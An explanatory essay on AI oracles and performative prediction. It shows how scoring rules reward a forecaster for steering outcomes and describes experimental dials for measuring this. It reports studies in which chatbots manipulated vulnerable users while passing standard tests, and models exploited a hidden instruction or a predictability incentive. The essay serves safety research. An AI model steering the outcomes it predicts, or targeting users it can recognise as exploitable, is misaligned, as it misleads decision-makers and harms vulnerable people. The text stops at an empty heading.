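# How to Give an AI Answerer Adjustable Influence over How Its Questions Resolve

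## What it means for an answer to affect its own resolution

An AI system that answers questions about the future can change that future, because people read the answers and act on them. Some AI safety researchers have proposed restricting powerful systems to making predictions. Such a system, which they call an oracle, would pursue no goals of its own, and this ought to make it safer than a system that acts. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) describes two ways the plan can go wrong when predictions affect outcomes. The system may push the world toward being more predictable, regardless of the effect on inflation, crime or healthcare, and its answers may become too unreliable to guide decisions. To test whether real systems behave this way, experimenters need to control how much an answer influences the outcome.

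Share prices are a good example. In *I tested an AI startup that claimed it could beat Wall Street*, Roberts (2026) compared earnings forecasts from the start-up Samaya with Wall Street's estimates, and Samaya did better 40 times out of 50. Suppose a system with that kind of record is asked, "Will this company's shares close above $50 on the last trading day of the quarter?" It answers 90%, and funds that trust it buy the shares, which helps raise the price.

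The system here is the *answerer*, which only answers questions and earns a score for its answers. The closing price is the *resolution*, the observed outcome that settles the question and determines the score. The *baseline probability*, p, is the chance of a close above $50 if nobody sees the answer. Suppose p is 80%. The reported answer is q.

*Leverage* is how much the outcome changes when the answer changes with everything else fixed. Suppose an answer of 80% prompts no trades because it matches the market's estimate, but each ten points above that attracts enough buyers to raise the chance of a close above $50 by two points. Leverage is then 0.2, and an answer of 90% makes the true probability 82%.

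The words "everything else stays fixed" matter because a good forecaster's answers correlate with outcomes without causing them. Rain follows a 90% rain forecast more often than a 10% one, but the forecast's leverage is still zero. In *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) use the notation P(Y | do(F)) for the probability of outcome Y when someone sets the forecast to F, as opposed to only observing that it was F.

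A prediction that changes the thing it predicts is a *performative prediction*. Machine-learning researchers adopted the term in 2020. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste et al., 2026) traces it to the philosophy of language, where saying "I apologize" performs the apology. The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that any economic forecast published with authority would disturb the economy it described, and he concluded that such forecasting could not work (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, *Performative Prediction*, 2023). A performative prediction can make itself more or less accurate. A video that a platform predicts its visitors will like gets a prominent spot and more clicks, while a road that a navigation service predicts will be clear fills up with cars.

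### Why the guarantee of honesty fails

Forecasters are usually scored with a *proper scoring rule*, a formula under which honest reporting gives the best expected score when the answer cannot affect the outcome. The simplest is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the answer and the outcome, counting 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it does not, so lower is better. With a baseline of 80% and no leverage, an honest answer of 0.8 has an expected penalty of 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. Exaggerating to 0.9 gives 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.81 = 0.17. Any other answer also does worse than 0.8. The logarithmic score is also proper, and Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, point out that it is the standard training loss of large language models with the sign flipped.

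With the leverage back at 0.2, the answer of 0.9 produces a true probability of 0.82, and its expected penalty falls to 0.82 × 0.01 + 0.18 × 0.81 = 0.154. This is lower than the 0.16 for the honest answer, and it is the lowest possible expected penalty, even though the answer overstates the real chance by eight points.

A little algebra shows where the gain comes from. If r is the true probability once people have reacted, the expected Brier penalty is

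(q − r)² + r(1 − r).

The (q − r)² part measures inaccuracy. The r(1 − r) part measures how uncertain the event is, and it shrinks as r approaches 0 or 1. Without leverage, r is fixed at p and the answerer can improve only its accuracy, but with leverage it can also make the event less uncertain. A small exaggeration adds little inaccuracy because the gap between q and r is squared. In the share example, raising the answer from 80% to 81% adds 0.00006 to the inaccuracy part and reduces the uncertainty part by 0.0012, roughly nineteen times as much.

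Other strictly proper scoring rules share this problem with the Brier score. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, proved that when the true probability drifts toward the forecast, however slightly, no strictly proper rule makes reporting the baseline optimal, except where the baseline is 0%, 50% or 100%. Chan also tried fining forecasters when an audit catches them misreporting. Bigger fines moved the best-scoring answer closer to the baseline, but no finite fine moved it all the way there. The direction of the distortion depends on how people react. If a confident forecast makes the event less certain, as when a candidate's supporters stay home because they expect to win, the best-scoring answer is less extreme than the baseline instead of more extreme.

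None of this contradicts the classical theory, which assumed that the forecaster cannot influence the event. Boeken and colleagues found this assumption stated explicitly in a 1956 paper by McCarthy.

### Allowing for influence, and using it

An answerer can take its own influence into account without doing anything wrong. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) describes a toy market in which a company's profit equals 70% of what it would have been without a prediction, plus 60% of whatever the oracle publicly predicts. If a company would have earned 6 and the oracle predicts 6, the company earns 7.8 and the prediction is wrong. The prediction that comes true is 10.5, since 4.2 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. This is a *self-consistent answer*, or fixed point, which is still correct after people have heard it and acted on it. An oracle that predicts 10.5 gives investors accurate information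 about what the company will earn once the prediction is public.

Self-consistent answers often exist. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, answered Morgenstern by proving that at least one exists whenever the outcome responds continuously to the forecast. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner illustrate the argument by plotting the outcome against the forecast inside a square. Any unbroken line from the left side to the right must touch the diagonal, where the two are equal. If the line has a break, a self-consistent answer may not exist. Boeken and colleagues imagine officials who impose social distancing whenever the forecast chance of a Covid wave exceeds 50%. If distancing always prevents the wave and a wave always occurs without it, every possible forecast is wrong.

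A question can also have several self-consistent answers, each of which would be accurate if published. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a newspaper's AI that predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers use the prediction to decide whether to withdraw their money. In their formula, 10%, 60% and 90% are all self-consistent. The expected Brier penalty is 0.24 for 60% and 0.09 for either of the others. A score-maximizer choosing among the three would therefore avoid 60% but be indifferent between 10%, which means the bank probably survives, and 90%, which means it probably fails.

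*Steering* means choosing an answer because it moves the outcome to one that scores better. The 90% share forecast is steering if the answerer picked it to get the 0.154, and it is also inaccurate. Picking 90% for the bank because 60% scores worse is steering too, but that forecast is perfectly accurate, so nobody would catch it by comparing forecasts with results. The answerer's reason for choosing an answer distinguishes steering from honestly allowing for one's influence, and that reason is harder to observe than whether the answer was right.

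Hardt and Mendler-Dünner quantify part of this by splitting a predictor's loss into learning, which is its loss on the world as it stands, and steering, which is the change in loss that comes from changing the world. Compared with the honest share forecast, an answer of 90% raises the learning loss by 0.010 (from 0.16 to 0.17), but steering then lowers the loss by 0.016 (from 0.17 to 0.154). The split measures how much the influence reduced the answerer's loss, but it can't show whether the answerer was trying to have that influence.

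### A ramp or a step

How steering grows with leverage is in dispute. It may rise smoothly, so that a little leverage produces a little steering, or it may stay near zero until leverage passes some level and then appear, perhaps abruptly.

A proof by Oesterheld and colleagues supports the smooth view. It shows that for a yes-or-no question under the Brier score, the gap between the best-scoring answer and the resulting probability is at most the leverage multiplied by the answer's distance from 50%. (If leverage varies with the answer, its largest value counts.) In the share example, this limit is 0.2 × 40, or eight points, which equals the actual gap. Halving the leverage also halves the limit at any given answer. However, the limit doesn't predict how large the gap will be. When the same researchers generated 948 random worlds with five possible outcomes each, the correlation between the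 strength of influence and the inaccuracy of the best-scoring answer was only 0.31. The proof also assumes an answerer that knows exactly how people will react and maximizes its score perfectly.

The same mathematics provides part of the case for a threshold. There is only one self-consistent answer if leverage stays below 1 everywhere, but there can be several if it rises above 1, as in the bank example. Around the 60% forecast there, each extra point of forecast adds about 1.2 points to the chance of a run. A small change in the forecast therefore justifies a further change in the same direction, and the answerer has very different futures to choose between.

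A model trained on historical records has no examples of its own answers changing anything. Hudson, Jermyn and Treutlein (2023), in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, argue that such data therefore don't determine how the model will behave once its answers do affect outcomes. It might keep predicting as if they had no effect, or it might take their effect into account. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) likewise argues that past data give a model no incentive either to consider its own effect or to ignore it. A model that treats the world as fixed until something reveals its influence could suddenly start steering outcomes.

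Some experimental evidence supports sudden changes of this sort. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) had a simple learner predict two random numbers, both averaging zero, so that zero was the right prediction for each. But predicting more than 0.5 for one number made the other less variable on the next round, and therefore easier to predict. Learners trained in the ordinary way did not exploit this. When an outer loop was added that periodically replaced the worst learners with copies of the best, learners often did, though the task and the loss function had not changed. The experiment shows that an incentive can go unexploited and then start to affect behavior. However, the jump came from changing the training method while influence stayed constant, so it remains unclear whether increasing influence alone would cause one.

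Both views could be right about different things, since the incentive to steer could grow smoothly with leverage while the steering itself starts abruptly. If steering increases gradually, measurements at leverage 0.05 and 0.1 help predict what happens at 0.4, but if it starts abruptly, finding none at 0.1 doesn't rule it out at 0.4. An experiment needs several intermediate settings to distinguish these patterns, because both would fit results from only switching influence on and off.

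### What an experimenter can vary

"More influence" can mean at least four things. One is how often answers matter. A fund might follow only every tenth forecast. Another is how much each answer matters. The fund might follow every forecast, but with a tenth of the money. If the price responds in proportion to the money, average leverage is the same in both cases, and an answerer that can't tell which forecasts the fund will follow has the same incentive in both. An answerer that can tell could use those forecasts to steer the price and answer the other nine in ten honestly.

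The third issue is whether the score reflects the influence. Armstrong and O'Rourke's "counterfactual oracle" is scored only on answers that nobody reads, so its published answers can move markets without affecting its score. The fourth is whether the answerer has information about its influence. *Conditioning Predictive Models* suggests a simple check. The first step is to tell a model that people will try to do whatever it predicts, ask what experiment they will run next and how it will turn out, and see whether it leans toward simple experiments. The second is to repeat the question after telling the model that people will ignore the answer.

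Krueger and colleagues call an incentive *present* if the behavior would improve the score, *revealed* if the learner would pick up the behavior given enough capacity and training, and *pursued* if the learner actually does it. Leverage that doesn't affect the score creates no incentive. Leverage that does may still go unused, because the training method hides the incentive or because the model hasn't learned that its answers have any influence. An experimenter who raises leverage and sees no steering has to know which of these is the reason.

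A *dial* is a part of the experiment that the experimenter adjusts to raise or lower leverage, and each of its values is a *setting*. There are three main ways to build one. The experimenter can let the answer affect the outcome in only a chosen fraction of episodes, the *episode share* f. The experimenter can also compute the outcome probability from a formula that mixes the answer with the baseline, giving the answer a *blending weight* α. Or the experimenter can have simulated or recruited people read the answer and act on it, and adjust the *feedback strength*, which is how far the outcome moves when the average forecast moves by one unit.

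## Letting answers count in only some episodes

The simplest way to adjust the answerer's influence is to choose at random whether anybody sees its answer. An episode is one question with its answer and its resolution. In a share f of episodes, people read the answer, and in the rest the experimenter hides it until the question has resolved. Changing f is easy, but whether this also changes the answerer's incentive to steer the outcome depends on which episodes the experimenter scores and whether the answerer can tell the two kinds of episode apart.

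Hiding some of the answers was originally a way to remove the incentive altogether. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's counterfactual oracle, a random event called an erasure occasionally hides the answer from everyone. After an erasure, an automated system waits for the outcome and rewards the oracle using a proper scoring rule. If no erasure occurs, the oracle gets zero reward and shuts down before people read its answer. The oracle therefore maximizes its expected reward by giving the expected outcome when nobody reads the answer. For a yes-or-no question, this is the baseline probability.

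Changing the erasure probability doesn't adjust the oracle's incentive to steer. The oracle's expected reward is the chance of an erasure multiplied by its expected score in an erased episode. Raising that chance from 1% to 50% multiplies the expected reward by fifty, but the same answer still maximizes it, so the incentive to steer is zero at both settings. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) proves more generally that a system can have an incentive to influence something only if a causal path leads from that thing to its reward. People's reactions to a published answer have no such path here, because the oracle gets no reward in the episodes where people react.

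Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the design on 26 fictional companies, with baseline profits running from 25 down to 0. Their oracle was a small neural network, with one hidden layer of 128 neurons, that took a company's identity as input and output a profit forecast. Publishing a forecast changed the profit to 70% of the baseline plus 60% of the prediction, as described earlier.

The oracle learned only from erased episodes, so it has no incentive to manipulate anyone. Its squared error in those episodes fell to zero, which means it learned the baselines. But every published forecast is too low by 30% of the baseline, as in the earlier case of a forecast of 6 and a profit of 7.8. This implies an average squared error of about 19 across the 26 companies.

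Hidden episodes also have to be free of other forecasts. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against asking a second oracle the same question when the first oracle's answer is erased. The first oracle might anticipate this and predict what will happen once people have read the second oracle's answer, instead of the baseline in which they read no forecast.

### Which episodes to score

For the dial to work, we have to score some episodes in which people read the answer. Scoring only those episodes doesn't work either, because the expected score is then f multiplied by the expected score in a read episode, so the best answer is the same at f = 0.01 as at f = 1. In the share-price example from the previous section, where the baseline is 80% and leverage is 0.2, the best-scoring answer would be 90% at every setting. The answerer would always have the full incentive to steer, and lowering f would only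 make it be scored less often.

Scoring every episode does make the incentive change gradually with f. The answerer must choose one answer to score well on average across read and hidden episodes, and f determines how much each kind counts. For the share-price question, the best-scoring answer is 80.6% at f = 0.1, 83.8% at f = 0.5, 88.4% at f = 0.9 and 90% at f = 1.

Armstrong and O'Rourke did not score published forecasts, but their profit rule shows what would happen if they had. Let b be a company's baseline profit and x the prediction. The error is x − b in a hidden episode and x − (0.7b + 0.6x), or 0.4x − 0.7b, in a read one. With squared error in every episode, the expected penalty is

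(1 − f)(x − b)² + f(0.4x − 0.7b)².

Setting the derivative with respect to x to zero gives the best prediction:

x = b × (1 − 0.72f) / (1 − 0.84f).

This is the *benchmark answer*, which a perfect score-maximizer would give at that setting. The table compares it with the best predictions under the other two scoring choices. The last column gives the forecast that would equal the company's average profit across read and hidden episodes. All figures are multiples of the baseline profit.

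| Episode share f | Score hidden episodes only | Score read episodes only | Score all episodes | Forecast equal to average profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 1.75 | 1.01 | 1.03 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.75 | 1.10 | 1.21 |
| 0.9 | 1.00 | 1.75 | 1.44 | 1.59 |
| 1 | none to score | 1.75 | 1.75 | 1.75 |

The benchmark rises slowly at first and then quickly. Going from f = 0 to f = 0.5 adds 0.10 to the multiple, and going from 0.5 to 1 adds another 0.65. Raising the prediction by one unit changes the error by a full unit in a hidden episode but by only 0.4 in a read one, because the profit there rises by 0.6 in response. Hidden episodes therefore affect the compromise more than read ones until they become rare. A real model that tracked the benchmark would barely change its answers below f = 0.5 and then raise them steeply, which might look like crossing a threshold.

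At f = 1, the benchmark is the self-consistent answer, which an honest forecaster would also give, so the upward shift is not in itself steering.

At settings in between, the lottery adds a small incentive to make the outcome easier to predict. A forecaster who only wanted to report the average profit at f = 0.5 would predict 1.21 times the baseline, and so would a network whose training treats each recorded profit as fixed. The benchmark is lower, at 1.10, because a lower prediction keeps the published profit closer to the unpublished one, so the outcome depends less on the lottery. Yes-or-no questions avoid this complication because a lottery between two probabilities produces another probability. On average, this also makes the episode share interchangeable with a blending weight.

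The share-price question is therefore better for measuring steering. An answer of 80% prompts no trades, so it is accurate at every value of f. An answerer that honestly allows for its influence never needs to give a higher number, so answers systematically above 80%, toward the benchmark, are a sign that it is being drawn toward the better score.

### Whether the answerer can tell which episodes count

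These benchmarks assume that the answerer doesn't know whether people will read a particular answer. If it does know, it can predict the baseline in hidden episodes and 1.75 times the baseline in read ones, whatever the value of f. Its average prediction is then 1 + 0.75f times the baseline, which rises linearly with f. An experimenter who plotted only the averages would see a smooth response to increasing influence, even though the answerer behaved the same way in read episodes at every setting.

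An imperfect clue also changes the effective value of f. Suppose the experimenter sets f to 0.1, and the question's wording correctly indicates 90% of the time whether people will read the answer. Out of 100 episodes, the "read" wording will appear in 9 where people read the answer and 9 where it stays hidden. When the answerer sees that wording, the chance that people will read its answer is 50%, so f is effectively 0.5 for those questions. Its best prediction is then 1.10 times the baseline instead of 1.01.

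Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models to win the approval of simulated users. Their main model was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from 2024. Another language model played the users and rated replies from 1 to 10. In each round, the researchers labelled the best-rated sixteenth of conversations "thumbs up" and the worst-rated sixteenth "thumbs down", trained the chatbot on these, and repeated the process with the updated version.

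In one of their four settings, the chatbot acted as a therapist for people struggling with problems such as gambling, drug use or anger. Some users were "gameable", meaning they gave high ratings to replies that encouraged the harmful behavior. The researchers varied the share of gameable users from 100% down to 2%, including 50% and 10%. Even at 2%, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behavior in gameable users but still gave everyone else appropriate advice.

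The chatbot could treat users differently because its notes on each user described the person's character. The researchers gave a chatbot trained at the 2% setting two versions of the same restaurant owner, who had been shouting at his staff and his wife. When the notes described him as receptive to feedback about his anger, the chatbot suggested exploring its causes. When they described him as believing the chatbot's advice was infallible, it told him to yell more often. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language found no difference between this chatbot and the original model, because the test questions didn't include such notes.

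The chatbot could also learn to target users from a clue unrelated to vulnerability. In follow-up experiments with equal numbers of gameable and other users, Williams and colleagues replaced the character descriptions with hints about favorite colors, red for gameable users and blue for the rest. The chatbot learned to target the red group faster than it had learned to target users described as gullible. When the two groups' opening messages were identical, it had to infer each user's type during the conversation and made more mistakes, behaving harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with the others. The researchers expected these figures to depend on the share of gameable users, because a chatbot that is unsure whom it is talking to has to consider how common each type is. An episode-share dial works only if the answerer is similarly unsure which type of episode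 it is in.

User approval differs from question resolution because the person the chatbot influences also awards the score, and higher approval is always better. An answerer is scored on how well its answer matches an outcome, so changing the outcome helps only if the answer and the outcome end up closer together or the outcome becomes more certain. In another setting, somewhat closer to forecasting, the chatbot advised people who were unsure whether to try something harmful. Its advice changed the chance that they did it, which affected their later ratings, but the chatbot still wasn't predicting anything. The experiment is therefore good evidence that training can find and exploit rare episodes that a model can recognize, but much weaker evidence about how readily forecasters steer outcomes.

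Later work suggests that the kind of clue matters a great deal. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) adapted three of the four settings and trained 11 models from 2023 and 2024, ranging from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. In the therapy setting, where the notes stated the user's vulnerability outright, larger models targeted gameable users less (a rank correlation of −0.84 between model size and targeting). In the other two settings, where the model had to infer vulnerability from the user's writing style, larger models targeted gameable users more (0.81 and 0.72). To find out why, the researchers modified one of these two settings. Casting the chatbot as a therapist was enough to remove the link between size and targeting, but the results came close to those of the therapy setting only when they also removed the differences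 in writing style.

Eshuijs and colleagues kept the share of gameable users at 50%, so they did not test whether 2% would still be enough. They give a reason to think this depends on the training method. They say that Williams and colleagues picked the extremes from 160 conversations in each round, so even an unlikely harmful reply could enter the training data if it earned a high rating. The method Eshuijs and colleagues used compared only five replies to the same message, and a model had to produce harmful replies fairly consistently before training could reinforce them.

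Much newer models can also pick up small clues, even without special training. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 customer-service assistants a hidden instruction to promote an option they would not otherwise have recommended. It then compared their replies to messages that differed by one sentence, such as whether money was "extremely tight" or "not an issue". Twelve of the assistants used customers' distress or financial strain to promote the option. GPT-6.1-sol was an exception, promoting it in at most 2.1% of replies. One sentence is enough of a clue for most of these models, though a model that can recognize an opportunity may not act on it.

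The best protection is to run the lottery after the answerer has submitted its answer, so that nothing in the question can reveal the result. The lottery should also run separately for each episode, because if it ran once per company, a network could memorize which companies' forecasts people read. If the experimenter must decide in advance because the two kinds of episode need different preparation, they can check for leaks by training a simple classifier to predict from the question alone whether people will read the answer. Jiang and colleagues ran a comparable check. They balanced their examples so that the customer's message alone did not predict the correct label, and included a classifier that saw only the message to confirm this.

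### The cost of rare episodes

Low settings of the dial also require a lot of data. Economists met a version of this problem in decision markets, where experts predict the results of several options and a manager uses the predictions to choose one. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2011) describes a manager choosing between two software developers. The market currently gives developer A a 60% chance of finishing on time and developer B an 80% chance. An expert thinks the right figures are 70% and 80%. The expert can earn money only by correcting A's figure, but if the expert is honest, the manager will hire B and nobody will find out how A would have done. The expert can therefore profit by pushing B's figure below 70%, so that the manager hires A.

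Chen and colleagues proved that experts have a strict incentive to be honest only if the manager chooses at random and gives every option some chance, however small. The scores must also grow as the chosen option's probability shrinks. In their simplest scheme, the manager divides each score by that probability, so a score for an option with a 1% chance is multiplied by 100. The manager can make bad choices as rare as desired, but as they become rarer, the most the manager might have to pay the experts grows without limit. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) adds that the experts' rewards become highly variable.

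Uncertainty about a decision can sometimes serve the same purpose as a lottery. *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021) describes a system in which people report at the same time, without seeing the reports used to judge theirs. Under certain conditions, their uncertainty about the decision is enough to keep them honest, even though the decision follows a fixed rule. For an episode-share dial, too, the relevant probability is the one the answerer faces given what it knows.

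However, dividing each score by the probability of its type of episode would defeat the purpose of the dial. If an experimenter divided the scores in read episodes by f and those in hidden episodes by 1 − f, both kinds would carry equal weight at every setting, so the benchmark in the company example would stay at 1.10 times the baseline no matter how often people read the forecasts. The weighted scores would also be very noisy at low settings. If every read episode earned the same score before weighting, the lottery would add 49 times as much variance to the read-episode part of the reward at f = 0.02 as at f = 0.5.

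The dial still works if the scores are left unweighted, but a low f produces few episodes in which the answer is read. Estimating a probability near 80% with a standard error of one percentage point takes about 1,600 of these episodes, which requires running 3,200 episodes in total at f = 0.5 and 80,000 at f = 0.02. The effect may be no larger than the two-point rise in the share-price example.

The answerer has to learn from the same limited data, and the reward for steering shrinks faster than f does. In the share-price example, the best-scoring answer beats an honest 80% by 0.006 Brier points per episode at f = 1 and by about 0.00004 at f = 0.1. Cutting the episode share tenfold makes the gain from steering 160 times smaller. A model trained at f = 0.1 might show no steering because it had too few episodes to discover such a small gain. With more training, the apparent threshold could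 move to a lower setting or disappear.

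## Blending the answer into the outcome

Another way to set the answerer's influence is to let every answer slightly shift the probability of the outcome. The experimenter must generate the outcome, for instance with a computer that draws "yes" or "no" at random. The experimenter chooses a baseline probability p, the answerer reports q, and the computer mixes the two into a probability r before making the draw. Every episode works the same way, so there are no hidden episodes for the answerer to recognize.

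Chan proposed two formulas for how a forecast changes the probability of an event. Under *drift*, the probability moves toward the forecast:

r = αq + (1 − α)p.

The blending weight α runs from 0, where the answer has no effect, to 1, where the true probability equals the answer. If p is 60% and α is 0.3, an answer of 80% makes the true probability 66%. Raising the answer by one percentage point raises the true probability by α percentage points, so α is the leverage. An experimenter using simulated or recruited people would have to estimate the feedback strength, but here the formula fixes it.

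Chan's example of drift is inflation. If forecasters predict that prices will rise quickly, people buy goods before their savings lose value, which pushes prices up. *Projecting Confidence* (Westwood, Messing and Lelkes, 2021) describes something similar on election night in 2018. The forecasting site FiveThirtyEight misread partial vote counts and briefly gave the Republicans a 60% chance of winning the House of Representatives. During that period, the betting market PredictIt put the chance of a Republican win above 50%, and yields on US government bonds briefly rose by a few hundredths of a percentage point. Some traders may have misread the same vote counts independently, so the forecast might not explain the whole movement.

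Under *reversion*, confident forecasts push the event back toward 50%:

r = 0.5ψ + (1 − ψ)p, where ψ = 4(q − 0.5)².

The weight ψ is 0 for a forecast of 50% and 1 for a forecast of 0% or 100%. Chan uses the earlier example of supporters who stay home because they expect their candidate to win. If the baseline is 90%, publishing a forecast of 90% cuts the candidate's real chance of winning to 64%.

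Researchers disagree about whether elections behave like this. Westwood and colleagues had people play a voting game, and players voted less often as the forecast moved away from 50:50. Gelman (2020) reviewed the argument that followed in *So what about that claim that probabilistic election forecasts depress voter turnout*. Oleg Urminsky pooled four similar studies he had run with Lucy Shen, covering 854 people, and found no significant effect on whether people intended to vote. Westwood's team replied that 93% of the people in their own survey said they would vote, which left little room for an effect, and that the effect appeared in the game because voting there had a cost. Gelman remained unsure whether forecasts could swing an election. Lower turnout also causes reversion only if the leading candidate loses more votes than the other one. *How are Voters Influenced by Opinion Polls?*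 provides some evidence for drift. In its survey experiment, people became more likely to vote for a party after learning that it was gaining in the polls, while parties that were losing ground got no sympathy votes.

Reversion is less suitable than drift for adjusting an answerer's influence. Chan's formula has no adjustable weight, although an experimenter could add one by multiplying ψ by a number between 0 and 1. More importantly, reversion moves the honest answer away from the baseline. With a baseline of 90%, the only self-consistent answer is about 78%. The best-scoring answer under the Brier score is about 70%, because a modest forecast keeps supporters voting and raises the real chance to 83%. If a model's answer fell from 90% to 70%, the experimenter would have to work out that 12 points of the fall were honest and about 8 were steering. Under drift, an answer equal to the baseline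 doesn't change the probability, so the honest answer is p at every setting.

### The benchmark answer under drift

The expected Brier penalty, (q − r)² + r(1 − r), multiplies out to q² − 2qr + r. Substituting the drift formula for r gives

(1 − 2α)q² − [2(1 − α)p − α]q + (1 − α)p.

When α is below 0.5, this is a bowl-shaped curve in q. Setting its slope to zero gives the lowest point, which is the benchmark answer:

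q = p + α(2p − 1)/(2 − 4α).

If the formula gives more than 1 or less than 0, the best answer is 1 or 0, respectively. Chan derived the same expression with an extra term for the penalty for failing an audit, which is zero here.

The benchmark multiplies the baseline's distance from 50% by (1 − α)/(1 − 2α). At α = 0.4 this factor is 3, so a baseline of 60% becomes an answer of 80%. The same factor follows from a biased-coin example that Hardt and Mendler-Dünner published with Juan Perdomo and Tijana Zrnic in 2020. They also worked out where a model ends up if someone repeatedly refits it to the latest outcomes as though its answers didn't affect them. Under drift, this model stays at the baseline at every setting below 1. An answerer will therefore approach the benchmark only if its training lets it benefit from its influence.

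For a baseline of 60%, the benchmark and its consequences are as follows.

| Blending weight α | Benchmark answer | Resulting probability | Brier penalty saved, compared with answering 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 61.25% | 60.1% | 0.0001 |
| 0.2 | 63.3% | 60.7% | 0.0007 |
| 0.3 | 67.5% | 62.3% | 0.002 |
| 0.4 | 80% | 68% | 0.008 |
| 0.444 | 100% | 77.8% | 0.018 |
| 0.5 | 100% | 80% | 0.04 |
| 1 | 0% or 100% | same as the answer | 0.24 |

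The benchmark moves more sharply as α increases. Raising α from 0 to 0.3 moves it by 7.5 points, and raising α from 0.3 to 0.444 moves it by another 32.5. This happens because the expected-penalty curve flattens as α approaches 0.5, so even a slight tilt moves its lowest point a long way. A perfect score-maximizer would seem to have crossed a threshold, even though its motives and abilities hadn't changed.

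The apparent threshold also depends on the baseline. For baselines above 50%, the benchmark reaches 100% at α = 2(1 − p)/(3 − 2p), which is 0.17 for a baseline of 90% and 0.29 for one of 80%. At a baseline of exactly 50%, the benchmark makes a true jump. It stays at 50% until α reaches 0.5, and above that 0% and 100% are equally good and better than anything in between. Averaging results over many baselines would blur these thresholds into a gentle slope, so it is better to plot each baseline separately.

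Part of the abruptness comes from the Brier score, which gives only a limited penalty for a wrong answer of 100%. Under the logarithmic score, that penalty is infinite. For the 60% question, the best-scoring answer under the logarithmic score is about 73% at α = 0.4 and 82% at α = 0.5, and it reaches 100% only at α = 1. If a model's answers rise sharply under one score and gently under the other, the scoring rule is a more likely explanation than a change in the model.

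Above α = 0.5, the expected penalty curve turns upside down, so the best answers are at the ends of the range. At α = 0.7, the expected penalty is 0.12 for answering 100%, 0.18 for answering 0%, and 0.24 for the honest answer. An answerer that learns by small adjustments and starts below about 42% will move down to 0%, even though 100% would score better. Two copies of a model could therefore push the outcome in opposite directions at the same setting, and averaging their answers would hide this.

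### How faint the reward is

For the 60% question, raising α from 0.1 to 0.4 multiplies the gain from steering by 64. At α = 0.1, the gain is about 0.0001, compared with an honest penalty of 0.24.

A gain this small is hard to notice when each score depends on a random draw. Suppose someone compared the average score for always answering 60% with the average for always giving the benchmark answer. The difference would equal two standard errors only after about 5,500 draws of each answer at α = 0.4, and about 5.6 million of each at α = 0.1. As with rare episodes, a model that shows no steering at α = 0.1 may simply have had too little data to learn that steering improves its score. The experimenter can reduce this problem by having the computer use r to calculate the expected penalty and give the answerer that, instead of drawing an outcome. This removes the noise, although a difference of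 0.0001 may still be too small to change a model much during training.

Rounding can create its own threshold. If an answerer reports only multiples of five points, its best answer to the 60% question stays at 60% until α reaches 0.167, so the answer shows no sign of steering below that value. The best answer then jumps to 65%, and to 70% when α reaches 0.3.

An experimenter can use Chan's audits to vary the incentive while keeping leverage the same. Chan thought it unclear how anyone could fine an algorithm, and noted that such an audit requires knowing the true baseline. A blended experiment avoids both problems because the experimenter sets the baseline and can subtract a fine from the reward. If the fine equals the squared distance between the answer and the baseline, the benchmark at α = 0.4 falls from 80% to 63.3%. Comparing models trained with and without the fine would help separate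 the effect of having influence from the effect of being rewarded for using it.

### Questions that ask for a number

The incentive to steer disappears if the question asks for a number instead of a probability. Suppose the answerer predicts a share's closing price, the price would have been b without a prediction, and the actual price is (1 − α)b + αx when the prediction is x. The error is then

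x − [(1 − α)b + αx] = (1 − α)(x − b).

Influence shrinks every error by the same factor. If b is $52 and α is 0.4, a prediction of $60 moves the price to $55.20 and misses by $4.80, while an honest prediction of $52 is right. If b is uncertain, the best prediction under squared error is the average of b for every α below 1. At α = 1, the price always equals the prediction, so every prediction is perfect.

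The two kinds of question differ in the uncertainty part of the score. Pushing the probability of an event toward 100% shrinks that part, but moving a share price from $52 to $55 does not necessarily make it more predictable. In this blend, the variance of the price is (1 − α)² times the variance of b, whatever the answerer predicts.

This result depends on the blending formula. In the 26-company test described earlier, the weights added up to 1.3, so the self-consistent prediction was well above the baseline. Krueger and colleagues' learners could benefit from steering because their predictions could make a number less variable. The incentive can also return if the experimenter asks whether the price will close above $50 instead of what it will be, because the answer is then a probability again.

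A numerical question is therefore a useful comparison, because the answerer has the same influence over the outcome but no reason to steer it. If its predictions drift from the baseline as α rises, the cause must be something other than steering, such as confusion about the instructions. The answerer may also become careless at high settings, because at α = 0.9 the squared-error penalty for a given mistake is only 1% of what it would be without influence.

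Boeken and colleagues suggest a scoring method that allows a similar comparison for yes-or-no questions. They proved that ordinary proper scoring rules can fail even when the forecaster predicts what will happen under each possible reaction to the forecast, so they estimate the inaccuracy part of the penalty separately. This requires at least two draws from the same probability r. With two draws, the penalty is (1 − q)² if both come up "yes", q² if both come up "no", and −q(1 − q), a small bonus, if they differ. The average is (q − r)². Making the event more certain no longer lowers the penalty, and under drift the honest answer is best at every setting below 1. Few real events happen twice under identical conditions, but a computer can easily make two draws. The experimenter can score one group of models with the Brier score and another with this two-draw score, keeping everything else the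 same.

### How far the best answer lies from a self-consistent one

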